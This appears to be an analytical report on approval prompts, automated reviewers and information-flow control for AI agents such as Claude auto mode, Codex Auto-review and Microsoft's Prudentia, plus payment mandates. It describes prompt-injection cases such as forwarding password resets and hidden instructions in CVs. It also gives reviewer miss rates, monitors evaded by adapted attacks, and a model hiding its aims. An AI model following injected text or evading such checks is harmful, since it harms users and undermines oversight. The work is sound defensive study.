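|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The columns compare bypass mode with auto mode for Claude, and Full Access mode with Auto-review for Codex. For Sol, the rates correspond to 137 successful attacks without Auto-review and 42 with it, a reduction of about 69%. Some of those 42 may never have reached the reviewer, which checks only actions that need approval.

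The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without review. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode's perfect score therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance, and is little evidence of how the reviewer would handle a model that had been fooled. Review prevented about 132 successes per thousand attacks with Sol and about one with Claude.

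The same decline makes human prompts less useful as agents improve. But an automated reviewer is easier to keep for rare cases because it doesn't take up anyone's attention. It does use computing power, but Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for this use in August.

Zero successes in 720 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.4% for each model. The uncertainty is larger than that because ten runs of the same scenario resemble each other. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that doesn't appear in the results. Attacks developed on one Claude model might transfer especially well to others, which would make Claude's score more impressive. But Anthropic may have trained the newer models to resist whatever had worked on the older one. Nobody refined the attacks against the models and reviewers in the table, as a determined attacker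 could.

The comparison with Codex is also out of date. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on July 17, 2026, and Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI released a new Auto-review shortly before the results came out. OpenAI has since replaced Sol with GPT-6 Astra, which resists injection better. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that used the browser.

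The tests compared agents with and without an automated reviewer. They didn't include people, so they don't show whether users answering prompts would have stopped the 42 attacks that got past Auto-review.

### Auto mode becomes the default

From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions started in auto mode by default for individual subscribers and for companies on the Team plan. Users who had chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. In March, Anthropic had still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

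Besides the injection test, Anthropic relied on its experiment with paid testers, in which auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands, and on records of real use. The records came from sessions in May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts that allowed such analysis. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database.

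These percentages would show which mode is safer only if the systems flagged a similar share of sessions in each, and Anthropic doesn't give those shares. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. The shares could plausibly differ, since an action that auto mode blocks might itself attract a flag. Users also chose their own mode at that time, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

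The manual sessions also include some from users with very broad allow rules, which auto mode sets aside, so the comparison may partly measure the harm that those rules let through.

InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic introduced sandboxing to reduce approval fatigue and the time lost to waiting. Trębacz and colleagues later gave similar reasons for Auto-review, saying that frustrated users switched to Full Access or approved commands they didn't understand. They also argued that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission.

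By August, Anthropic had added the injection results but still emphasised productivity. It reported that auto mode users in business accounts completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), though this may be because more productive developers adopted auto mode sooner. According to Vorwerck, Claude also worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, but an increase is expected from a mode designed to remove interruptions.

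Better resistance to injection therefore helped Anthropic justify the new default, but it had started removing prompts ten months earlier because of fatigue and lost time. OpenAI released Auto-review before it had an agent that reliably resisted injection. Nearly one attack in five still succeeded against Sol, which came out later, when it had full access. Developers may remove prompts because people answer them badly, even while the prompts guard against a real danger.

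### The remaining misses

Willison, who had objected that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, worries more about injection than about accidents. An attacker can target the reviewer's weak points and keep trying until something gets through, so a low average miss rate offers less protection against attacks than against accidents. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that a successful attacker could use to do harm.

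Anthropic made a similar case in a May 2026 article on containment. It wrote that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate" and said it had put most of its engineering effort into limiting what agents can reach. Auto mode and sandboxing can run together. The reviewer can judge whether an email fits the user's request, and the sandbox can keep a hijacked agent away from login credentials even if the reviewer makes a mistake.

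Anthropic still advises reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, and OpenAI is just as cautious about relying on the reviewer alone. Trębacz and colleagues reported that people and automated attackers had misled Auto-review into approving commands, and said that OpenAI didn't expect such a system to ever offer firm guarantees. They also warned that Auto-review isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims.

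Some customers also limit their use of auto mode. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who turns it off when working on production systems and verifies each call by hand.

### Emails and purchases

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, on the same plans as in August. The change affects much more than coding. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude has been able to send email through Microsoft 365 since July if an administrator allows it, and in September Anthropic began making the abilities of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, available in any conversation.

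How an email is reviewed before Claude sends it now depends on the permission the user has set for the sending tool. Under "Needs approval", Claude asks before each use in manual mode. In auto mode, it sends the email without asking unless the automated check flags it as risky, as Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains. Under "Always allow", most tools skip the automated check as well. Users who want to see every email have to choose "Always ask", which Anthropic is still rolling out. Their answer then replaces the automated check, so nothing else reviews the email.

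A user who never opens these settings may therefore stop getting a prompt before Claude sends a message. If an injected instruction leads the agent to forward a password reset, the automated reviewer has to catch it. For browser actions, the reviewer can see the latest screenshot, which helps it interpret a click but also exposes it to text on the page. Anthropic says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in the other apps, but the published figures cover only Claude Code and don't measure how often the reviewer stops a bad email or lets a harmless mistake through.

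Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Claude from making purchases or financial transactions in every mode, so auto mode has no purchase prompt to remove. The rule is less clear outside Chrome. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users to switch to manual approval for tasks such as making purchases, which suggests that Claude can sometimes make them. If Claude makes a purchase through a connected service, the permission for that tool presumably determines whether the user gets a prompt.

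Some protections remain in auto mode. Claude Cowork asks before it permanently deletes files, except when it operates the user's computer directly. In Chrome, Claude still needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information into a website or to give another service access to an account.

Anthropic initially left enterprise customers on manual approval, but their default now varies by product. The table lists the defaults as of November 2026, according to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation and its guide for organisations.

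| Where the session starts | Pro, Max and Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor | Auto | Auto |
| Claude apps | Auto, rolling out since late October | Manual |
| Cowork side panel in Chrome | Auto | Auto |

Administrators can turn auto mode off or choose a different default. Claude Code still starts in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law. Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's platform are also moving toward automated approval. Since early November, the platform's setup assistant has given a new agent's built-in tools a policy called "Judge risky actions" by default, according to Anthropic's changelog.

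The new defaults are in some tension with Anthropic's advice. Its guides advise people to closely supervise tasks that involve money or messages sent in their name, or to consider switching back to manual approval. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* gives the university's users the same advice about messages and purchases. The default matters most for people who never read the guides, since those who follow the advice will keep their prompts.

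Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve Slack messages or emails. He doesn't like Claude to act for him when he is communicating with another person, a reason unrelated to attacks. An automated reviewer can judge whether a message looks safe, but it can't supply the consent of the person whose name is on it. Anthropic nevertheless holds users responsible for every message Claude sends on their behalf, including those they never saw.

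## How Microsoft's Prudentia counts the approvals an injection defence saves

Automated reviewers reduce approval prompts by having a model judge each action. Prudentia, an agent developed by researchers at Microsoft, instead uses software that tracks where its data came from and asks the user only if an injection could have influenced an action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) count the approvals this saves and treat the saving as a benefit of the defence.

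### Labels on data

The technique, information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. Software labels every piece of data that enters the agent. The user's request counts as trusted, while anything an outsider could have written, such as the body of an email, counts as untrusted. Anything the agent derives from several sources takes the most restrictive of their labels, so a summary of nine trusted documents and one untrusted email is untrusted.

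The model's input, or context, has a label too. It starts as trusted and becomes untrusted once the agent reads untrusted text, because nobody can reliably tell which part of the input led the model to a decision. Before a sensitive action, ordinary software checks the label and lets the action go ahead if the context is trusted. Otherwise, it blocks the action or asks the user.

In the inbox example, the context becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads the mail. The agent can still write its summary, but if an injection gets it to try forwarding a password reset to a stranger, the attempt fails the check. The same attempt would fail if the agent had read only a harmless newsletter, because the check doesn't depend on whether the mail contains an attack.

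Labels can also record who may read something. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, what it writes may go only to people who could read both, and Alex is the only one. The agent therefore needs approval to reply to Marco. Labels can catch some ordinary mistakes like this even when nobody is attacking.

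Kolluri and colleagues combine the two kinds of label for tools that send data. The agent may send data without asking if its context is trusted or if every recipient is already allowed to read it.

### Keeping untrusted text out of sight

An agent that starts by reading mail soon has an untrusted context, and then has to ask the user to approve nearly every action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that avoids this by storing untrusted text and showing the main model only a name for it.

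Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague on Slack. FIDES stores the emails under a name, which the main model passes to a second model that has no tools. The second model writes the summary, FIDES stores that too, and the main model sends it without reading it. An injection in one of the emails can't redirect the main model, but it can still spoil the summary, for example by telling the second model to leave it empty.

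Some tasks require the main model to read the text. If the user asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email, it can't plan until it has read them. FIDES lets the model open the stored email, but the context is then untrusted for the rest of the task.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its checks on. But with no attacker present, FIDES completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent. Many of those tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the checks are designed to prevent.

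Kolluri and colleagues argue that figures like these are unfair to information-flow control. Earlier studies let the unprotected agent act as though a person had approved everything, but counted each action that FIDES blocked as a possible failure. Developers who worry about injection would make the unprotected agent ask before every sensitive action. If both agents can ask a person, the labels show which questions are unnecessary, a benefit that completion rates don't measure.

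### Two ways to count approvals

To measure this benefit, Kolluri and colleagues count the actions in each task that fail the check and so need the user's approval. Call this number *v*. They then define two measures:

Human-in-the-loop load = the sum of *v* over all tasks the agent completed

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with *v* ≤ *k*) ÷ (all tasks attempted)

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without approvals, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with as many approvals as it needs. The following four tasks are invented.

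| Task | Completed? | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Move a meeting to Friday | Yes | 0 |
| Pay the bill described in a file | Yes | 1 |
| Do ten jobs listed in an email | Yes | 10 |
| Rebook a flight | No | 4 |

The load is 0 + 1 + 10 = 11. TCR@0 is 25% (one task in four), TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@10 is 75%. TCR@∞ is also 75%, because the flight task would have failed with any number of approvals.

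The four requests in the failed task don't count towards the load. Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed tasks because in those their agents mostly repeated the same forbidden action, and a user would soon have stopped them. A real user would still have answered some of those requests, so the load understates the interruptions. An agent can also reduce its load by failing at the tasks that need the most approvals. If this one had given up on the ten jobs, its load would have dropped from 11 to 1, so the load needs to be read alongside the completion rate.

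### Endorsing an email

The ten jobs come from the paper's example of an email containing a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a sensitive action. If the agent simply opens the email, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions.

Prudentia, which runs on top of FIDES, can instead ask the user to endorse the email, that is, to certify its contents as trusted. If the user agrees, the software changes the label to trusted and the agent does all ten jobs without another prompt. In the invented set, the load falls from 11 to 2 and TCR@1 rises from 50% to 75%.

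Prudentia also tells the model about the labels and each tool's rules, and has it write a plan before it opens any hidden text. The model is instructed to request endorsement if it expects to take more than one sensitive action after opening the text. Otherwise it should open the text without endorsement and let the user decide on any single sensitive action that follows. In one recorded run, the user wanted descriptions of three appointments and a link for resetting a password. The agent only had to display the results, so it opened everything and finished without asking the user for endorsement or approval.

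The rule depends on the number of actions, not on what they would do. An email with instructions to create ten calendar entries would lead to a single endorsement request, and so would one with instructions to make ten bank transfers.

### Results on AgentDojo and WASP

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo. The first asked for approval before every sensitive action. The second was the same agent with labels added, so it asked only when an action failed the check. The other two were FIDES and Prudentia. The table gives each agent's load, with TCR@0 in brackets.

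| Model | Always asks | Labels added | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 (28.0%) | 39.4 (38.4%) | 7.8 (50.3%) | 23.8 (42.5%) |
| o3-mini | 48.2 (24.3%) | 32.4 (35.5%) | 18.8 (50.1%) | 16.4 (59.1%) |
| o4-mini | 48.6 (32.8%) | 34.6 (42.5%) | 36.8 (53.2%) | 19.2 (59.4%) |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 (35.1%) | 40.4 (43.4%) | 41.3 (57.1%) | 7.3 (72.7%) |

Adding labels made the load up to 1.5 times lower without changing how many tasks the agent completed. In the paper's main comparison, which covers o3-mini and o4-mini, Prudentia had a load up to 1.9 times lower than FIDES and completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks without approval.

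The other two models gave very different results. With GPT-4o, Prudentia had three times the load of FIDES and completed fewer tasks without approval. This is partly because FIDES failed more often with this model, completing 56% of tasks even with unlimited approvals. With GPT-5, Prudentia's load was 5.7 times lower than FIDES's, and it completed slightly more tasks. Planning around the labels seems to require a capable model. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better.

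Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's approach, Prudentia's reduces prompts without requiring the developer to trust the model to resist an attacker's text. A better model lets Prudentia ask for approval less often because the model finds more ways to do the job without exposing itself to that text.

The absolute numbers are small, however. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, and with o3-mini the agent that always asked needed about 0.8 approvals per completed task, compared with about 0.24 for Prudentia. About 87% of the tasks completed by the agent that always asked took no more than one approval. The benchmark therefore contains few jobs like the ten-item email, where endorsement would help most and a user would be most likely to tire of the prompts.

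On WASP, a test with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia needed no approvals and attackers never diverted it. The agent that always asked needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and the site, and attackers diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases. But the user's tasks were only to upvote a post or leave a comment. Prudentia could do both without reading what strangers had written, so it had no reason to ask. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads.

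The comparison also overstates Prudentia's advantage because the other agent asked for approval so often. On WASP, that agent needed approval for every click and every piece of typed text, whereas OpenAI's browser agents ask only before the riskier steps. People who use an automated reviewer already see hardly any prompts, so information-flow control could interrupt them more, though it would give them firmer protection.

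Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, the average AgentDojo task cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the simpler agent with labels. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost.

### Whether the labels are right

The protection holds only if the labels and rules are correct. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A developer doesn't know which attacks will come and has to guess which sources an attacker could reach.

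Those guesses can be wrong in either direction. Microsoft worked with GitHub on labels that mark files and issues from private repositories as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, any injection in it would presumably be trusted too. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the version of FIDES released for developers also treats a tool with no label as trusted. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads support tickets, the agent can act on a malicious ticket without asking for approval.

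Labels that are too strict bring back unnecessary prompts. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested FIDES on scenarios with known answers. FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 of the 140 cases where untrusted data had not influenced the action. It missed 23 of the 40 cases where the influence was indirect, for example because the data had changed which step the agent chose. Costa and colleagues had acknowledged that FIDES doesn't stop information from leaking through the agent's choices. They considered a stricter rule impractical because it would forbid most outside actions once the agent had read anything confidential.

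Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. Even perfect labels wouldn't stop an agent from emailing the wrong person named Mike, because the context may be fully trusted.

### Whether the user is right

Kolluri and colleagues counted Prudentia's approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would grant each one. They didn't test it with people. They also report that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo, but this assumes that a person would reject every injected action that reached them. That is a large assumption, since Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The WASP result is more reliable because Prudentia blocked those attacks without asking anyone.

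A user endorsing an email has to decide whether everything in it is safe for the agent to follow, rather than whether one step is acceptable, as when approving an action. Endorsing may sometimes be easier. For example, a user who was expecting a to-do list from a colleague can recognise it at a glance, without knowing anything about shell commands.

Spotting an attack is harder when the danger is invisible or looks ordinary. In one attack that Li and colleagues tested, a CV contained a hidden note that the agent could read but a person would easily miss. Across their nine scenarios, only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% had said they were confident of spotting AI risks. Participants were not asked to approve anything, and they might have looked harder if they had been.

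*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) shows that an attacker may need to write only one clause. It pairs ordinary work emails with versions that are identical except for a clause claiming authority the user never gave. Two injection detectors, given only the emails, did little better than guessing. Unlike the detectors, a user knows what they authorised, but they still have to notice the clause.

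The user also has to foresee what the agent might do with the email. The paper's rule for sending data lets the agent send to any recipient without asking, as long as the context is trusted. If the ten-item email has an eleventh line asking for password resets to go to an outside address, endorsing the email removes the prompt that would have shown that address. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users lift secrecy labels in advance, because whether to share something depends on the situation, but endorsement can have much the same effect.

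### Fewer questions, larger mistakes

Suppose an attacker has planted three harmful instructions in the email, and users catch half of the harmful emails or actions they review. An average of 1.5 harmful actions get through whether users approve each action separately or endorse the email. But all three get through half the time with endorsement, compared with one time in eight with separate approvals, because a single careless click on the endorsement lets in everything. Separate prompts also give the user later chances to become suspicious and go back over the list.

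Endorsement is therefore safer only if people examine one email more carefully than they would ten actions. They might, since they have fewer questions and each one matters more. In the study by Tang and colleagues, people almost always looked closely when Operator asked them something directly.

But asking users for approval less often may not be enough. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and the students in the app store experiment grew careless even though they saw only a handful of warnings a day.

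Harmful requests are still rare with Prudentia. With o3-mini, its approval load was 2.9 times lower than that of the agent that always asks. Even if every prompt it removed were harmless, a rate of one harmful request in 1,000 would rise only to about one in 345, so the user would still have good reason to expect the next email to be fine.

None of the studies with human participants discussed here compares endorsing a document with approving the actions that follow from it. Hossain and colleagues came closest by testing a screen that traces a file back to its sources, much as labels could, but they asked about actions, and every participant answered the same number of questions. A direct test would require ten approvals from one group and one endorsement from another, with the same hidden instruction in the email, and would run long enough for both groups to get used to the requests.

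### From the paper to products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a public bug report containing an injected instruction to post the contents of a secrets file as a comment. The agent may open the file, but its context then counts as private, so the software blocks the public comment. Developers can turn the block into an approval prompt that names the tool and the label responsible. Microsoft concedes that these approvals are still coarse and has asked for ideas on explaining them better. GitHub's command-line coding agent has a similar experimental feature.

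In both releases, the confirmation prompts are about actions. Microsoft describes planning around the labels, which Prudentia does, as a future direction for agents. Other researchers are trying to help agents finish tasks that the labels would block. *APPA* (2026) presents a system that offers a blocked agent permitted ways to continue. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and the agent completed 64% to 91% of its tasks.

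Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, already has a prompt that resembles endorsement. When an agent fetches a web page, the editor's older agent software prompts the user to approve contacting the site and then, separately, adding the page's content to the conversation. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, approving the content doesn't exempt later actions from approval, so a careless click does less harm than it would in Prudentia. Users can also turn this prompt off for a whole domain.

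Microsoft plans to remove that software in February 2027. According to the VS Code security guide, its replacement prompts the user before contacting a site but has no separate prompt for reviewing the page before the model uses it.

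## Approving plans, spending limits and consequences instead of single steps

Prudentia reduces approvals by working out which actions an injection could have influenced. Other proposals leave the decisions with the user but change what the user approves, when the agent asks, and what the prompt shows.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. The survey also covers research systems, and the designs differ in how much a single approval permits.

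| The user approves | One "yes" covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A command | That command, once | Claude Code's default prompts |
| A batch | Several related actions | IsolateGPT, a research system |
| A plan | Every step in the plan | Devin, a coding agent |
| A class of actions | All later actions of that kind | "Always allow" in Manus, a general-purpose agent |

Approval prompts also vary in detail. Some contain only the question "Allow this action?", while others show the raw command, an explanation of the risk, or the exact changes to a file. The most informative prompts tend to be for plans and file changes. Prompts for single commands are much more common and usually show only the command, which may not reveal its effect.

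Wang and colleagues argue that agents will still need users' input even as models improve. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out limits that the user has in mind, and no model can recover information it never received. They suggest looking for these gaps before the task starts, while the user is still thinking about it, so that the agent has fewer reasons to interrupt later.

### Approving a plan

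Suppose that before the inbox agent opens any mail, it has to show the user a plan to read the unread messages and then write a summary. No email can have influenced this plan, because the agent hasn't read any yet. If the harness holds the agent to the plan, a later attempt to forward a password reset email fails, even if the user isn't watching.

This protection depends on software enforcing the plan. If the plan is only text in the model's input, an injection can still make the model deviate from it. Plans also leave details open, so a user who approves "Answer the messages that need a reply" doesn't know who will receive what. And if the jobs are listed in an email, as in the Prudentia example, an attacker may have written part of the plan.

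Devin asks the user to approve its plan and, later, the finished code changes. The second check works for code that isn't in use yet, but an email would already have been sent by then.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people engage with them. But someone who rejects a plan for being too complicated might still miss a malicious step in one that looks sensible. None of the studies discussed here tested whether people notice a rare harmful step after approving many harmless plans.

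### Spacing out the checks

An agent can also pause during a long task so the user can check the work so far. Zhou, Roy and colleagues developed a model for timing these pauses in *When Should Users Check?* (2025). They first watched eight people supervise existing agents. When a result looked wrong, the participants usually went back through the steps to diagnose the error, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid the work from that point.

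The model estimates how long each part of this process takes, along with the agent's chance of getting each step right. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time needed to finish the task correctly is the sum of three parts:

- the time to confirm the work at step *j*
- P(no error between *i* and *j*) × the best expected time from *j* onward
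- for each step *m* between *i* and *j*, P(first error at *m*) × (time to diagnose the error + time to correct it + time to redo steps *m* to *j* + the best expected time from *m* − 1 onward)

An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and chooses the next checkpoint that gives the lowest expected time. Checks are more worthwhile when the agent is unreliable or the work would take a long time to redo.

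To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an agent fills an online shopping basket in ten steps of 20 seconds each. The user will check the basket at the end, and could also spend eight seconds checking it after step five. A mistake in the first half spoils all the later work, so if the user finds it only at the end, the agent has to repeat the second half too, which takes another 100 seconds.

| Chance of a mistake in the first half | Expected time saved by the halfway check | Time spent checking |
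|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 8% | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 2% | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |

The check is worthwhile at 20%, breaks even at 8%, and wastes time at 2%, so a developer with a more reliable agent has a reason to remove it.

Zhou and colleagues tested their approach with 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Participants did each kind of task once with the model's checks and once with only a final check. The extra checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

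These results support adding a few checks to an agent that otherwise never asks for approval. The study didn't include a group that approved every step, so it doesn't show whether someone who approves every command would do as well with fewer prompts.

It also did not test rare attacks. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look carefully. The model assumes that a check always reveals an error, but in 5 of 40 trials, participants in the initial study failed to identify the error. The model also relies on the agent's accuracy in ordinary work, but an attacker can target a step where the agent is normally reliable and the next check is far away.

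The model accounts only for time, so it treats emailing the wrong person as no worse than picking the wrong item if both take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding money and risk to the model, or requiring a check before high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is.

A check can become worthwhile again when money is at stake. Suppose an injection causes one purchase in 10,000, and each such purchase loses the user $2,000. The expected loss is 20 cents per purchase. If the user's time is worth $18 an hour, an eight-second check costs 4 cents, so it pays off if users catch more than 20% of the bad purchases. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is below that threshold, while participants in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of unrequested actions, well above it. Neither group faced rare fraudulent purchases, so this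 calculation isn't enough to decide whether to keep the prompt.

### Showing the consequence

A well-timed prompt doesn't help if it hides the harm. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the agent is allowed to read the raw rows, write files and email the auditor, but together these steps break the user's rule. Changing the prompt's appearance slowed habituation in the app store experiment, but here it wouldn't show the user what is in the attached file.

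Researchers have also shown that attackers can make approval dialogs misdescribe the action. Hossain and colleagues therefore take the details in their approval prompt from software outside the agent. This software records each tool call and tracks where each file came from. If the details change after the user approves, the software checks the action again.

Their prompt, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. It then explains the combined effect: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The user can open the records behind this statement. The prompt leaves the user to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

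The table adds the ledger's results to those for the short description and the full log from Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The log and the ledger contain the same facts and differ only in how the screen organises them. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad requests with the ledger than with the log, but the groups were small, and the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, rather than from how the screen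 organised them.

Half of the requests in the experiment were bad, so it is a poor test of rare attacks. If one request in 1,000 were bad and people stayed just as alert, they would spend about 12 hours answering ledger prompts for each bad action they stopped, compared with about 10 hours using the short description. The ledger would let fewer bad actions through, but it wouldn't save people time. In practice, people would probably become less alert, and Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare.

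Software can also use the records behind the ledger to stop actions without asking a person. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that compares each proposed action with the user's restriction. Without it, two small open-weight models carried out a harmful action in 110 of 240 attack runs. When software blocked every action that the monitor flagged or couldn't assess, the number fell to 13. Legitimate tasks completed fell only from 214 to 206 out of 240. But the monitor depends on complete records, and its detection rate for violations that build up over several steps fell from 86% to 75% when attacks were adapted to evade it.

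Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitoring software block clear violations and send uncertain cases to the user. A more cautious design could send the user everything the software flagged or couldn't assess. In their tests, that would have included 113 of 120 violations and 7 of 120 harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 were a violation, about one in 60 of those reaching the user would be. Users would have much more reason to read each prompt, but most prompts would still be false alarms.

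### Approving a purchase now or in advance

Spending limits are easier to enforce than a rule such as "send only summary totals", because software can compare a price with a limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed limits to let an agent buy things while the user is away. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 companies supported the protocol's launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal.

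The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes two ways to buy. If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs its contents. The user then sees the final basket on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software instead of a language model, and signs the purchase there. A hijacked agent can still put the wrong item in the basket, but it can't swap the basket after the user has signed.

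If the user will be away, they sign an open mandate, which sets limits on a later purchase. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol AP2* gives the example of buying limited-edition sneakers from a named shop as soon as they go on sale, if they cost less than €250. The agent later fills the basket and signs the purchase itself. The merchant and the payment provider use ordinary code to check the purchase against the limits, so a purchase at €260 fails regardless of what text the agent has read.

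Unlike a confirmation prompt, a spending limit doesn't depend on the user's attention at the moment of purchase. But an injected agent can still make bad purchases within the limit. If the mandate allows any running shoes under €250, an attacker could use a web page to get the agent to pay €249 for a pair worth €20. A mandate that names the shop prevents this, but the agent might still choose the wrong size or, if the mandate doesn't fix the delivery address, send the shoes to someone else. A price limit also wouldn't have helped in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where a poisoned travel tool inflated a competitor's price.

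An attacker might also influence the limits, because the agent drafts the mandate that the user signs. If the user asks for shoes under €250 and a hijacked agent drafts a limit of €2,500, the user has to notice the extra zero on the trusted surface. Signing the mandate is therefore another confirmation prompt, although a number is easier to check than a shell command.

Losses from repeated purchases could also add up. The specification forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. A hijacked agent may ignore this rule, so payment providers need to refuse a second use themselves. If they do, ten open mandates of €250 put at most €2,500 at risk.

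The specification also recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows. Wang and colleagues found that permissions in other agents tend to grow with each "always allow", and that only two systems in their survey let users narrow them again. Expiry should help with this problem. But users who tire of signing mandates could still sign very broad ones, as many Claude Code users have done with rules for Python.

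AP2's specification defines data formats and checks but reports no user tests. It therefore provides no evidence on whether people choose sensible limits or would notice one altered mandate after signing dozens of good ones.

The protocol's first version covered purchases with the user present, and according to AP2, working groups at FIDO, an industry body for authentication standards, will continue the standardisation. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a similar way for the companies involved in a payment to see what the customer authorised an agent to do. Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026), a September article from Germany's central bank, describes the market share of agent payments as small and most products as being at an early stage.

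### What payment law still requires

European law generally requires strong customer authentication for online payments, which means payers must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. Exceptions include some small payments and payments that a merchant initiates, such as a monthly subscription charge. If an agent's purchases counted as merchant-initiated, the user might not have to authenticate each one.

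Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that agents' purchases don't count as merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation. When a customer tells an agent "buy me this", the customer has triggered the payment, not the merchant. The MIT exception also requires the customer to give the merchant a mandate, but an agent's mandate usually authorises the agent. On this reading, the signed limits for the sneakers wouldn't be enough to qualify. The customer could instead give the merchant a standing mandate, but would normally have to authenticate when setting it up online.

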